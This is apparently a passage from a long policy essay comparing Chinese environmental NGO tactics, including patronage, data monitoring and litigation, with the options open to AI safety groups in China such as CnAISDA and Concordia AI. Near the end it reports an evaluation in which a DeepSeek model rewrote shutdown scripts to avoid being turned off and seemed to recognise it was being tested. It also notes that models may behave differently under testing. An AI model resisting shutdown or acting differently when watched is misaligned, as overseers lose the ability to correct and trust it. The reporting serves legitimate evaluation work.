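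All of this happened before Xi Jinping took power in 2012 and moved more decisions to the top of the party. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policy making under Xi has departed from the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, using his programme for merging civilian and military technology as a test case. Agencies still compete, but an official now risks more by taking a dispute to the newspapers.

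### Useful, small and quiet

Spires studied groups with weaker connections, many in the southern province of Guangdong. Some had registered as companies and others had not registered at all, yet they worked openly. He called their relationship with officials "contingent symbiosis", meaning that officials tolerate an illegal group as long as it is useful to them and causes no trouble.

NGOs are useful to local officials as a source of *zhengji*, or political credit, which means achievements the officials can report to their superiors. One local authority resisted an activist's plan for a programme for migrant workers' children, even though it would cost nothing. The officials agreed once he set a target of 400 people, because that gave them a number to report. Another group sent student volunteers to teach in poor villages. Some village officials welcomed the volunteers and claimed the credit,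 but others turned them away. One of the group's leaders suspected that the officials who refused feared outsiders would notice bad schools or missing money.

Censorship helps unregistered groups. Officials in Beijing learn little about them from the press, so they depend on reports from local officials, who don't want to reveal that they allowed an illegal organisation. Activists told Spires that a group could do almost anything if it didn't get too big.

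Mertha's groups needed publicity, which Spires's groups had to avoid. Spires's model is of limited use for AI safety. A small group could perhaps run a training course for students this way, but the central government treats AI as a national priority and writes the important rules in Beijing, so a group that wants to change those rules can't stay unnoticed. It would have to work as Mertha's groups did, which requires an agency with both a reason and the authority to object.

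### The Nu River dams

The best-known campaign of this kind concerned the Nu, which rises on the Tibetan plateau and runs through a deep gorge in Yunnan province before it enters Myanmar. In 2003 the provincial government and Huadian, a state-owned power company, planned to build 13 dams on it. Yu, Chen and Middleton, in a 2019 history of the plans, put the investment at 89.65 billion yuan and the expected income at more than 30 billion yuan a year. The local prefecture, in one of China's poorest regions, expected about 1 billion yuan a year in tax. Yu Xiaogang, the lead author, runs Green Watershed and helped lead the campaign, so his judgements about the campaign's success need checking against other accounts.

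UNESCO made the surrounding area a World Heritage site on 3 July 2003. Yunnan had pushed for a clause limiting the listing to land above 2,000 metres, which left room for dams in the valley below. A week after the listing, Huadian and its partners set up a company to build them. In August the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, approved the plan within days.

The State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA), the national environment agency, had much less influence than the planners. But the new Environmental Impact Assessment Law took effect on 1 September 2003 and allowed SEPA to challenge the developers' environmental report, which followed older rules from 1992.

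Mertha reconstructed much of what happened next from interviews. On 16 August somebody told Wang Yongchen, the radio journalist from Green Earth Volunteers, about the dams and asked her for experts who could give SEPA arguments to use in a meeting with the planners. She suggested He Daming, a professor at Yunnan University. In early September SEPA held a forum of more than 70 experts, and Professor He was the only one from Yunnan who opposed the dams. Mou Guangfeng, a SEPA official who worked on impact assessments, felt isolated and also asked Wang for help. She told him the agency must stand firm.

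The campaign then grew quickly. In October Wang's group collected 62 signatures against the dams from people in science, the arts, journalism and environmental work. Liang Congjie of Friends of Nature used his seat on the national political advisory body to help a forestry researcher submit a petition. In Yunnan, Green Watershed wrote a proposal with the provincial branch of a minor party that had until then always supported government decisions. Newspapers across the country covered the dispute, though not always in Yunnan.

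On 18 February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project. He said a large dam scheme that "draws high social attention" and environmental controversy should be "cautiously studied". Mertha says the assessment law took effect on 1 December and credits opponents with delaying Huadian until then. The law was already in force in September, so that deadline probably mattered less than he suggests.

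### What happened to the dams afterwards

Wen had suspended the dams without cancelling them, and the dams' supporters soon copied the campaigners' methods. They cultivated friendly writers, some of whom called river protection a Western plot. A power company in Yunnan set up an 800,000-yuan prize to support research at the provincial academy of social sciences, whose former president edited a book in favour of hydropower. Officials moved about 140 households out of a village called Xiaoshaba to make way for a dam that was never built.

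The prefecture also turned to smaller dams on the Nu's tributaries, which attracted far less press coverage. By 2008, according to media reports that Yu and colleagues cite, 45 companies had agreements to build 85 power stations there. Some developers built inside the World Heritage site.

In early 2013, shortly before Wen retired, the central government revived the main project with five dams. Jacobs (2013) reported that the decision stunned environmentalists. In January 2016, Yunnan's party secretary stopped further small hydropower and mining on the Nu and backed a national park. Later that year, the national power and hydropower plans for 2016 to 2020 included no dams on the Nu (International Rivers, *Great News for China's Last Free-Flowing River*).

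Even that was less final than it sounded. The prefecture's party secretary said that the park would not affect hydropower development, and the park's planned boundaries left out the river. Local officials began to describe dams as irrigation and flood-control projects. When Green Watershed asked for the river basin plan, the authorities replied that it involved state secrets.

The Nu still has only two dams on its main course, both near the headwaters. Sabillo (2025), in *Asia’s longest free-flowing river faces threats of dams and diversions*, reported that communities along the river feared hydropower development. Sxcoal's *China unveils 15th "Five-Year Plan" for new power system* names several rivers where the government wants more hydropower by 2030. The Nu isn't among them, though the article lists only the main projects.

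### How much credit the NGOs deserve

The NGOs probably deserve much of the credit for the 2004 halt. SEPA had its own objections, but Mou asked for outside help because he was losing the argument inside government, and Wen cited public attention as one of his reasons. But the campaigners had no legal power to challenge Huadian's report, so they depended on SEPA at least as much as it depended on them.

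The NGOs' influence on the 2016 decision to drop the Nu dams is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues note that three groups met the National Energy Administration early that year and that seven signed an open letter. They call both effective because the later plans left the Nu out. But the energy officials had other reasons to drop the dams. Leavenworth (2016), in *China May Shelve Plans to Build Dams on Its Last Wild River*, found that China had more electricity than it could use and that power lines out of the gorge would be difficult to build. An earthquake in neighbouring Sichuan had killed 80,000 people in 2008, and in 2011 two geologists warned Wen that no dam could withstand movement of the Nu fault. In 2014 investigators arrested Bai Enpei, a former Yunnan party secretary who had supported hydropower. Yu himself told Leavenworth that the arrests had made officials less ambitious.

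The campaign's main achievement was therefore to delay the dams. If Huadian had started building in 2004, it might have finished some of them before the electricity surplus appeared. The delay allowed twelve years for other causes to take effect, and NGOs contributed to some of these. For instance, they asked UNESCO's World Heritage Committee to intervene, and the committee later pressed China for reports on the site.

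Such a delay would be harder to win in AI. A river stays undammed while officials argue, and Huadian couldn't build without central approval. If regulators delayed one company's model for a year, its competitors would continue developing theirs, and the company itself might keep training better ones.

### How patronage fails

Spires found that support came from individuals within the government, often just one person in an office. When that person retires or changes jobs, the group may have to start again. Around 2008 Pan Yue, the deputy head of the environment agency who had courted NGOs most openly, lost much of his public role. A new official can also help. The official who took over Nu prefecture in 2013 led a delegation to American national parks and came back wanting a national park in Nu.

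Sympathetic agencies also tend to be weak. In January 2005 the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA) ordered 30 large projects to stop because they lacked environmental approval, and NGOs publicly supported the order. One of the projects was the Xiluodu dam on the Jinsha River. Its developers completed the paperwork and then built one of the largest hydropower stations in the world. SEPA could make developers follow the approval procedure, but it could not stop a project that more powerful agencies wanted.

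A patron in Beijing may be little help in the provinces, where many groups work. In 2004 authorities in Yunnan warned local media not to name the NGO Green Watershed. That May the group took 14 villagers from the Nu River to meet people displaced by an older dam at Manwan, some of whom were living by collecting rubbish. Yu and colleagues credit the visit with helping to raise compensation in Yunnan from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan per person, but write that it also had serious consequences for Green Watershed. It was much harder for Yunnan officials to put pressure on Wang Yongchen, who lived in Beijing and worked for national radio.

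Officials take risks too. Cha Chaoou, who ran Nu prefecture's anti-poverty programme, said that hydropower wasn't the only way to help the poor, and he soon lost his post.

### Two whistleblowers

Two later cases give some idea of how much a backer helps when the police become involved. Both come from *Environmental Activism from Above and Below*, by Dui Hua, an American human rights organisation that follows the cases of Chinese prisoners.

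In March 2018 Lei Ping complained online about illegal quarrying and waste disposal near a national conservation area in Guangdong. Police accused her of spreading rumours and detained her. Lei volunteered for the China Biodiversity Conservation and Green Development Foundation, which has government funding, and the foundation published a letter calling for her release. She was released after ten days, and Dui Hua believes this was partly because of the public outcry.

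Ji Shulong, a villager from Jiangsu province, had no such backer. She told environmental authorities in Beijing that local officials planned to bring back a chemical park notorious for pollution. After the park took about 13 hectares of farmland for a landfill, she led villagers to the capital to petition the government. She served two years in prison for "picking quarrels", a vague public-order offence, and resumed her complaints after her release. Police detained her again in October 2017, and she had spent 21 months in custody when Dui Hua wrote about her in 2019.

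The contrast fits the idea that state-backed organisations protect people, but two cases are weak evidence. Ji had a previous conviction and had organised other villagers, while Lei had only complained online. The foundation's letter may not have shortened Lei's detention, because ten days is an ordinary administrative penalty. Liu Shu, who founded an environmental group in Hunan, received the same penalty in 2016 after she tested soil for heavy metals.

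If the foundation did make a difference, it did so by speaking publicly for a volunteer. An AI researcher who exposed a dangerous model would need an employer or partner willing to do the same. Universities and state laboratories have the necessary standing, but they have more to lose than a conservation foundation.

### How insiders built CnAISDA

The founders of CnAISDA, the official AI safety network, had little need to look for patrons. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the network's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Most of the people it identifies were already advising the government or had worked in it.

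Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that wrote the science ministry's AI ethics norms in 2021. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national AI governance committee and has briefed the UN Security Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the network's most prominent public champion, although its website doesn't mention her.

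Several of them had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Britain and the United States gave them a model to copy in November 2023, when both governments announced AI safety institutes at a summit in England. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists said they would like a Chinese institute too. The next month the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The leaders didn't specify which risks, but supporters of an institute could now cite a party decision.

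Several institutions then tried to become the national institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national research network. There was no official announcement until CnAISDA held its launch event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

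DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Neither Zeng's own Beijing safety institute nor Concordia AI is on the list. Singer and colleagues think a network spared the government from choosing a winner. Mertha's theory would predict this kind of result, since rival institutions each got a place and none gained authority over the others.

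CnAISDA has little documented official backing. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and the Paris summit's official programme described it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found the claim of support credible but couldn't establish which part of the government had given it. They thought one possibility was the state planning agency, which also approved the Nu dams.

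The CnAISDA network can speak for Chinese institutions abroad and advise the government at home. As of June 2025, it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models, but the network doesn't, and it can't compel companies to act. The most concrete promises from Chinese developers came through a different body, the AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed its safety commitments.

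Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA's founders may have influenced Xi, who in April 2025 spoke of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for monitoring and emergency response. The timing is consistent with this, but Xi has many advisers and the ministries had their own concerns. Diplomacy was probably a bigger reason for the government to support CnAISDA, because China had been absent from the international network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024. Premier Li Qiang's main proposal at the World AI Conference in July 2025 was a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

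CnAISDA may have gained staff or duties since then. Its founders remained active in 2026, but the clearest examples of their work were not under CnAISDA's name. Yao signed the London statement in April, and the Tsinghua college he leads opened its safety hub in July. Neither is evidence that CnAISDA has become an institute that can test models or delay a release.

CnAISDA is a discouraging precedent for independent groups in one respect. People worried about catastrophic risk can get official recognition in China, but the people who did so through CnAISDA already had professorships, committee seats and, in Fu's case, a career in the foreign ministry. Friends of Nature, by contrast, had to persuade a cultural academy to accept it as an affiliate.

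### Working through a state laboratory

Concordia AI has found a partner inside the official network, Shanghai AI Lab. Together they wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which came out in July 2025. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, and it sets two warning levels. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release, and if it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment.

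The laboratory then tested a range of recent models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the thresholds are now more useful than the results.

Concordia AI gained a lot from the partnership. Tests on this scale take computing power and specialised staff that a small social enterprise would struggle to pay for. Officials and companies are also more likely to read a document with a state laboratory's name on it. The name has mattered more since Beijing attacked American calls for a slowdown, because critics will find it harder to dismiss a red line as a foreign idea when it comes from a Shanghai institution.

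The main drawback is a loss of independence. Shanghai AI Lab develops large models, so it would have to follow the safety rules that Concordia AI helped it write. If one of the lab's models crossed a red line, Concordia AI would have to choose between publishing the result and keeping its partner. But the lab runs the tests and could withhold a result, so Concordia AI might never face that choice openly. The partnership may also complicate work with Americans. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, and Singer and colleagues expect this to create barriers for other institutions in the same network.

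The framework also has nobody to enforce it. SEPA could at least demand a proper assessment from Huadian because a law required one. Shanghai AI Lab has no similar power over Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the agencies that regulate them have concentrated on political content. To turn a red line into a rule, Concordia AI and the lab would have to persuade one of those agencies to adopt it.

A group in this position can limit the damage by keeping more than one patron. Concordia AI already has advisory posts elsewhere, and it publishes its own risk monitor. It could also agree with a laboratory, before testing starts, on which results both sides will publish. The laboratory could still break the agreement, but it would have to explain its decision to a partner that knew the results.

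## Measuring and publishing data

A group that makes its own measurements does not have to wait for a laboratory or a ministry to release data. Chinese environmental groups take their own readings or gather official ones from scattered government websites, then arrange them so readers can compare cities or companies. They publish the results and take them to people who can act on them, such as regulators who can fine a factory, companies that buy its goods, or residents who can complain.

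Much of the pressure comes from comparing factories with each other. A manager can dismiss a single emissions figure as normal for the industry, but will find it harder to explain why the factory ranked last out of thirty.

### The air-quality campaign of 2011

In the winter of 2011 a monitor at the US embassy in Beijing recorded 522 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, which the embassy labelled "hazardous". The official Chinese description was "light pollution", according to Dialogue Earth.

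The embassy and the city were measuring different things. Since 2008, the embassy had published hourly readings of PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across that can travel deep into the lungs. The city's index was based on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and larger particles, averaged over a day and across many stations. Officials could therefore report fairly mild pollution without falsifying anything, though residents who could barely see across the street had good reason to doubt them.

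Environmental groups in Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan, Guangzhou and other cities responded with the "Let's monitor air quality for the motherland" campaign. Volunteers took readings with portable monitors, and the groups asked the government to publish PM2.5 figures and add PM2.5 to its air quality standards. The portable monitors were less accurate than those at a proper monitoring station, but their readings showed that the US embassy had not made up its figures.

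Less than two months after the campaign began, the government issued revised standards that included PM2.5. By January 2013, 74 cities were publishing readings in real time. Later that year the State Council issued an action plan with PM2.5 targets for the most polluted regions, and China met all the plan's targets by the 2017 deadline. Beijing's average PM2.5 level fell by 63.1 per cent between 2013 and 2021, to 33 micrograms per cubic metre, and the national average fell from 72 to 30.

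Beijing's 2021 figure was the city's first below the national limit of 35, which equals the most lenient of the World Health Organization's interim targets. The organisation's guideline was 10 when China set the limit and has been 5 since 2021.

### How much the campaign caused

The environment ministry had started work on the standard before the campaign. Its draft of November 2010 included PM2.5 only as a reference value that cities did not have to meet. A second draft, in November 2011, made it a binding limit. Public anger grew a great deal in the year between the drafts. The campaign contributed to this, as did the embassy's readings and the property developer Pan Shiyi, who polled his millions of social media followers on whether China should adopt a PM2.5 standard. The campaigners probably helped to make the limit binding and to bring it forward, but their influence can't be separated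 from Pan's or the embassy's.

They can claim less credit for the cleaner air. In a 2019 study of the years 2013 to 2017, Zhang Qiang of Tsinghua University and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to stricter industrial emission standards, better industrial boilers, the closure of outdated plants and cleaner household fuel. The government had also cut pollution before without a citizens' campaign. Between 2006 and 2010 it reduced sulphur dioxide emissions by about 14 per cent, mainly by making power stations install and run scrubbers.

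Still, the government could hardly have held provincial leaders to PM2.5 targets in 2013 if nobody had been measuring PM2.5. The campaign's most plausible contribution to cleaner air was helping to create the data that Beijing later used to judge its officials.

An AI safety group could try something similar by testing for a danger that official tests leave out. It would have a harder time getting the public to care, because few users will ever notice whether a chatbot can help somebody make a pathogen, whereas Beijing's residents could compare the official report with what they saw outside.

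### The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs

The best-known Chinese group working with data is the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), which the former journalist Ma Jun founded in Beijing in 2006. Its staff began by copying records of pollution violations from government websites and newspapers into a searchable map. This was a fairly safe way to criticise a company, because a firm that disputed an entry had to argue with the environmental bureau that had issued the penalty.

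IPE's first phone app covered air quality, river water and pollution sources in 338 cities. Users could see some factories' emissions in real time and send photographs of dirty rivers to the local environmental authorities. In 2015 Chai Jing, a former state television presenter, featured the app in *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog, and so many people downloaded it that the servers were overloaded. Censors removed the film from Chinese websites within about a week, but IPE kept its app.

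The present version, Blue Map, dates from early 2016. It combines official air and water data with IPE's own data and users' pictures, and the environment ministry gave formal permission for this, according to Fengshi Wu in *China's Effective Greens and Gaps in Climate Activism*. Wu, a political scientist, writes that IPE was ahead of every state agency in putting pollution information online, and that national and provincial agencies later came to IPE and cooperated on its terms. IPE therefore found its patrons by first building something officials wanted to use, whereas the Nu River campaigners had relied on personal contacts in the environment agency.

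By about 2022, Blue Map drew on 5,000 sources and held more than 60 types of data on 12 million firms. Most of the sources were platforms run by environmental, water, work safety and weather authorities, and the rest included companies' own disclosures. A firm can appear in a database like this without having broken any rule, so the 12 million total is not a count of known polluters.

IPE also pressures polluters through their customers. Losing a large customer may matter more to a supplier than a small government fine. IPE encourages large brands to check their suppliers against its records. A brand that finds a violation can ask the supplier to explain it publicly, fix the problem and sometimes pay for an outside audit. IPE then ranks the brands by how well they do this.

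The most famous test of this method involved Apple. In 2010 IPE and other groups wrote to 29 technology brands about heavy-metal pollution from their suppliers, and Apple declined to discuss individual factories. After the groups published two critical reports in 2011, Apple opened talks with them and later allowed outside audits of some suppliers. Wu also credits IPE's published data for changes in how Apple and Foxconn, which assembles Apple's phones, handled industrial waste.

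Ma Jun told Dialogue Earth that the supply-chain ranking had prompted 20,000 suppliers "to make changes or disclosures". The figure is his own, and it does not separate suppliers that made changes from those that only disclosed their emissions and may be releasing as much waste as before.

### Experiments on ratings and complaints

Better evidence comes from two field experiments. Since 2009 IPE has rated cities on whether they publish the pollution information that central rules require. In a study published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2019, Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues randomly chose which of a further group of cities would be rated. The rated cities complied better with the disclosure rules within a year, and the improvement lasted into a second year with further ratings. Public and media attention to pollution didn't appear to increase. The researchers concluded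 that the ratings had made it easier for the central government to monitor local officials.

The second experiment tested complaints about individual factories. For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues had volunteers report firms that broke emission limits, choosing at random which firms to report publicly on social media and which to report privately. Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, and private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to a complaint.

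These results seem to conflict on whether the public matters, probably because officials respond to whoever can cause them trouble. City officials who ignore disclosure rules have most to fear from their superiors, who can read a rating even if the press doesn't cover it. But when a regulator ignores a complaint on social media, he or she has to worry about everyone else who can see it.

The cities were breaking a central government requirement to publish, and the factories were exceeding legal limits, so neither experiment shows that a rating works where there is no rule to enforce. Chinese law sets no comparable limit on how much help an AI model may give with a biological weapon before the developer must withdraw the model. A regulator who receives a bad test result may therefore have no obvious violation to punish.

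### Data that groups could not get

Groups that compile official data also reproduce its errors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when Chinese cities automated their air monitors, which made it harder for local officials to manipulate readings. Reported levels of coarser particles (PM10) immediately rose by 35 per cent. A group that had accurately copied the earlier official data would therefore have understated the pollution.

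Some records never become public, as Green Taihang found with Hebei's steel capacity. Friends of Nature had similar trouble in 2022. Liu Jinmei of Friends of Nature told Dialogue Earth that the year had been "one long process of being knocked back". The group had asked for energy-saving audits and energy consumption data, and the authorities refused almost all of its requests, citing commercial sensitivity.

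Soil pollution was an even more sensitive subject. In 2013 a Beijing lawyer asked the environment ministry to publish what it knew, and the ministry replied that the information was a state secret. The following year it released a summary of its national survey, which showed that 16.1 per cent of sampled sites exceeded pollution limits. The summary did not identify the sites, so a farmer could not use it to check a particular field.

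Liu Shu, the founder of the environmental group Shuguang Green, collected her own samples from soil and rice paddies around Dongting Lake in Hunan province and tested them for heavy metals. One sample exceeded the national limit by 715 times. In January 2016 she wrote that her group had faced repeated harassment since it started work in 2013. That October the state security bureau in Changsha, the provincial capital, detained her for ten days.

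Dui Hua cites the case as evidence that the authorities can treat environmental surveys as state secrets. That may be right, but she was accused of revealing secrets related to "counterespionage work", which doesn't seem to fit soil sampling. The officers may have been punishing her for something else, such as talking about her dealings with them. Other groups would still have had reason to be wary of testing soil, since they couldn't tell why she was detained.

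Accurate evidence didn't protect Zhang Wenqi either. Zhang, who had worked for a biochemical company in Shanghai, found in 2014 that two factories in Henan province were releasing ammonia and heavy metals while making a dye for carbonless copying paper. The environment ministry investigated his complaints and rejected them in 2015. He kept filing them anonymously, and a year later the provincial environmental bureau confirmed his claims and ordered the factories to stop making the dye. Police detained him in March 2017, accusing him of using a false identity to fabricate claims for personal gain. A court later sentenced him to 17 months for damaging the companies' reputations. Their parent company, a major local taxpayer, claimed to have lost 800,000 yuan.

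Carbon emissions are harder for NGOs to check than smoke, which they can photograph, or river water, which they can test. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and Chinese factories had no online monitoring of it when Dialogue Earth spoke to Friends of Nature, so NGOs depended on what companies chose to disclose. IPE and another group, Green Jiangnan, ranked 30 listed steelmakers using public documents and drone photographs, and some of the firms then published data and plans. Disclosure was compulsory only for companies in the national carbon market, which at first covered only power generation. Even there, IPE found that 347 of 2,162 firms had not disclosed all the required information. In 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium to the market, so more companies now have to report, but outsiders still depend on them to report accurately.

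### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The closest equivalent to Blue Map in AI safety is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began in late 2025. Its first report assessed models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Much of the method is running existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, on every model. Each model gets a Capability Score for how well it performs tasks that could be dangerous, such as exploiting a flaw in software. It also gets a Safety Score, which draws on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it and answers honestly. The platform combines these in a Risk Index, which is high for models with a high Capability Score and a low Safety Score. Like IPE, Concordia AI mostly makes scattered information comparable.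 Developers already test their own models, but they use different tests, and outsiders cannot easily check the results.

*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the first report, found that the highest Risk Index had risen over a year in all four areas. It rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. These are changes in an index that Concordia AI designed, not in the probability of a disaster.

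OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. The scores of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, rose at first and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. The biological risk score of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply, as did the loss-of-control risk score of Grok, from the American company xAI. The ranking did not split neatly by country. But now that the Chinese government has attacked Anthropic by name, a Beijing-based group that ranks Claude among the safest models may have to defend its tests more carefully.

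The results also depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40 per cent of models refused more than four fifths of the time, but on another only 15 per cent did. A developer with a bad score can reasonably ask why Concordia AI used one set and not the other. The result on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, looks more reliable because the benchmark used 31 methods. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

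Developers have since replaced most of those models. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Version 2.0 followed on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The rise could reflect much more capable models, but it could also come from new tests or a new scale in the new version, so the indices should not be compared directly with the percentages from 2025.

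### What outsiders cannot test

Anyone can test a publicly available model, just as anyone can take a water sample from a river. Chinese developers make this easier than most, because many release open-weight models, which a group can download and run without the company's permission. The group can then check whether the model is still safe once a user removes the filters around it.

The models that companies use internally are more like carbon emissions, because only the company knows about them. An outside monitor can't test a system before release, count how often employees found a model doing something dangerous, or see how often customers misused one. Developers are also disclosing less about training data and model size, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The average score on one transparency index fell from 58 to 40.

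Foreign groups have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies largely on their public policies, research and disclosures, with a survey to fill the gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to the survey, nor did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade in such an index may partly reflect how little information a company provides.

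AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, much as some factories run their filters only when they expect an inspector. An inspector can avoid detection by sampling the river at night, but a tester has no simple way to hide a well-known benchmark, which a model may recognise from the wording of the questions.

Publishing a finding may also carry legal risks. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have generally barred researchers from publishing flaws in network products before the maker has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. It is unclear how far these rules cover methods of tricking a chatbot. Concordia AI's scores avoid much of this risk because they show how often a model fails without explaining how to make it fail.

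### Who has acted on the results

The clearest response from a developer came in November 2026, when Concordia AI published a test that DeepSeek had commissioned of one of its own models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran these tests itself, unlike in its partnership with Shanghai AI Lab.

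The test compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that the model was less capable of harm than the leading open and closed models in every area tested, including harmful manipulation, a new area. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was also much safer than its predecessor.

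The model did worse on other tests. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Without external guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 per cent, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Concordia AI urged caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

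DeepSeek is now paying Concordia AI, which also ranks it against its competitors. A fixed fee removes the incentive to flatter the client in a single report, but the evaluator may still hope that flattery will win it a second contract. The shutdown result is some evidence that Concordia AI did not soften its findings. But neither the contract nor the model's improvement over its predecessor shows that DeepSeek changed the model because of a bad score from Concordia AI.

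The same caution applies to other developers. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Both steps address risks that the platform measures, but the companies had other reasons to take them, including government pressure and the chance of an embarrassing attack.

There is even less evidence that regulators have used the scores. China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biology in September 2026, two months after version 2.0 appeared, but official standards writers had already included loss of control in their framework a year earlier. In the DeepSeek report, Concordia AI listed the platform and its selection for a European Union workshop on outside evaluators among its credentials, but mentioned no case of a Chinese regulator acting on its results.

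Concordia AI does have an official goal to cite. Its *AI Safety in China #23* explains that in October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law to say that the state will strengthen AI risk monitoring and evaluation. But the provision is a general promise of government support, and state bodies can carry it out themselves. CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, already runs its own safety tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register to take part, and CAICT issues certificates and publishes results. Official stations similarly took over PM2.5 monitoring from the volunteers who started it. CAICT would replace Concordia AI's work less completely if it tests only the companies that sign up, since Concordia AI can also rank those that would rather not be tested.

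Foreign buyers and regulators may be more responsive. European Union law uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek may have wanted a report it could show in Europe. If European customers start asking for outside tests before they adopt a Chinese model, they could influence DeepSeek as Apple influenced its suppliers.

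## Suing in the public interest

When officials and companies ignore a group's findings, the group may be able to go to court. Public-interest litigation lets a body sue on behalf of the public even if it has suffered no harm itself. In China, who can bring such a suit depends on the subject. Some environmental NGOs can sue, but consumer groups can do so only if they are official associations. Procuratorates, the state prosecution offices, can sue in more than a dozen fields. None of these rules mentions AI, so an AI safety group has to work out which arrangement lawmakers would probably copy.

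### Who may sue, field by field

Since 2013 China's Civil Procedure Law has allowed organisations to sue in the public interest if another law gives them that right. At first no other law gave it to environmental groups, and courts turned away even the official All-China Environment Federation. In January 2015, Article 58 of the Environmental Protection Law gave the right to groups that met two main conditions. A group had to be a social organisation registered with the civil affairs department of a city large enough to have districts, or at a higher level. It also had to have worked on environmental protection for five years in a row without breaking the law. Courts had to accept a suit from any group that qualified, and the group could not profit from it.

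The Supreme People's Court loosened the rule that month. It accepted registration with a district of Beijing or another province-level city, so Friends of Nature, which was registered with a district, could sue. It also let groups sue outside their home region, which matters because a Beijing group has less to fear from officials in Yunnan than a local group does. By an official estimate, about 700 groups qualified. Companies, informal networks and university centres did not qualify.

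Some lower courts still read the conditions narrowly. In 2015 courts in the Ningxia region refused a suit by the China Biodiversity Conservation and Green Development Foundation over waste in the Tengger Desert because the foundation's charter did not mention "environmental protection". The Supreme People's Court ruled in the foundation's favour in January 2016.

Consumer law is much stricter about who may sue. Article 47 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, as revised in 2013, reserves public-interest suits for the China Consumers Association and its provincial counterparts, which governments set up and help fund. An independent group may advise shoppers or help one of them sue, but it can't sue on behalf of them all. This provision did not exist in 2008, when milk containing melamine made babies ill. Even if it had, their parents would have depended on an official body to bring a public-interest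 suit.

Article 70 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, takes a third approach. If a company breaks the law in a way that harms many people, three kinds of body may sue: procuratorates, the consumer organisations that already have standing, and organisations chosen by the internet regulator. An NGO could in theory sue, but only if the regulator had chosen it.

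### The Changzhou soil case

In September 2015 a school in Changzhou, in Jiangsu province, moved to a campus across the road from land where three chemical companies had run factories. Pupils began to complain of rashes and other symptoms, and in April 2016 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that nearly 500 had health problems. Friends of Nature and the Green Development Foundation sued that month to make the companies clean up the land or pay for the work, and apologise.

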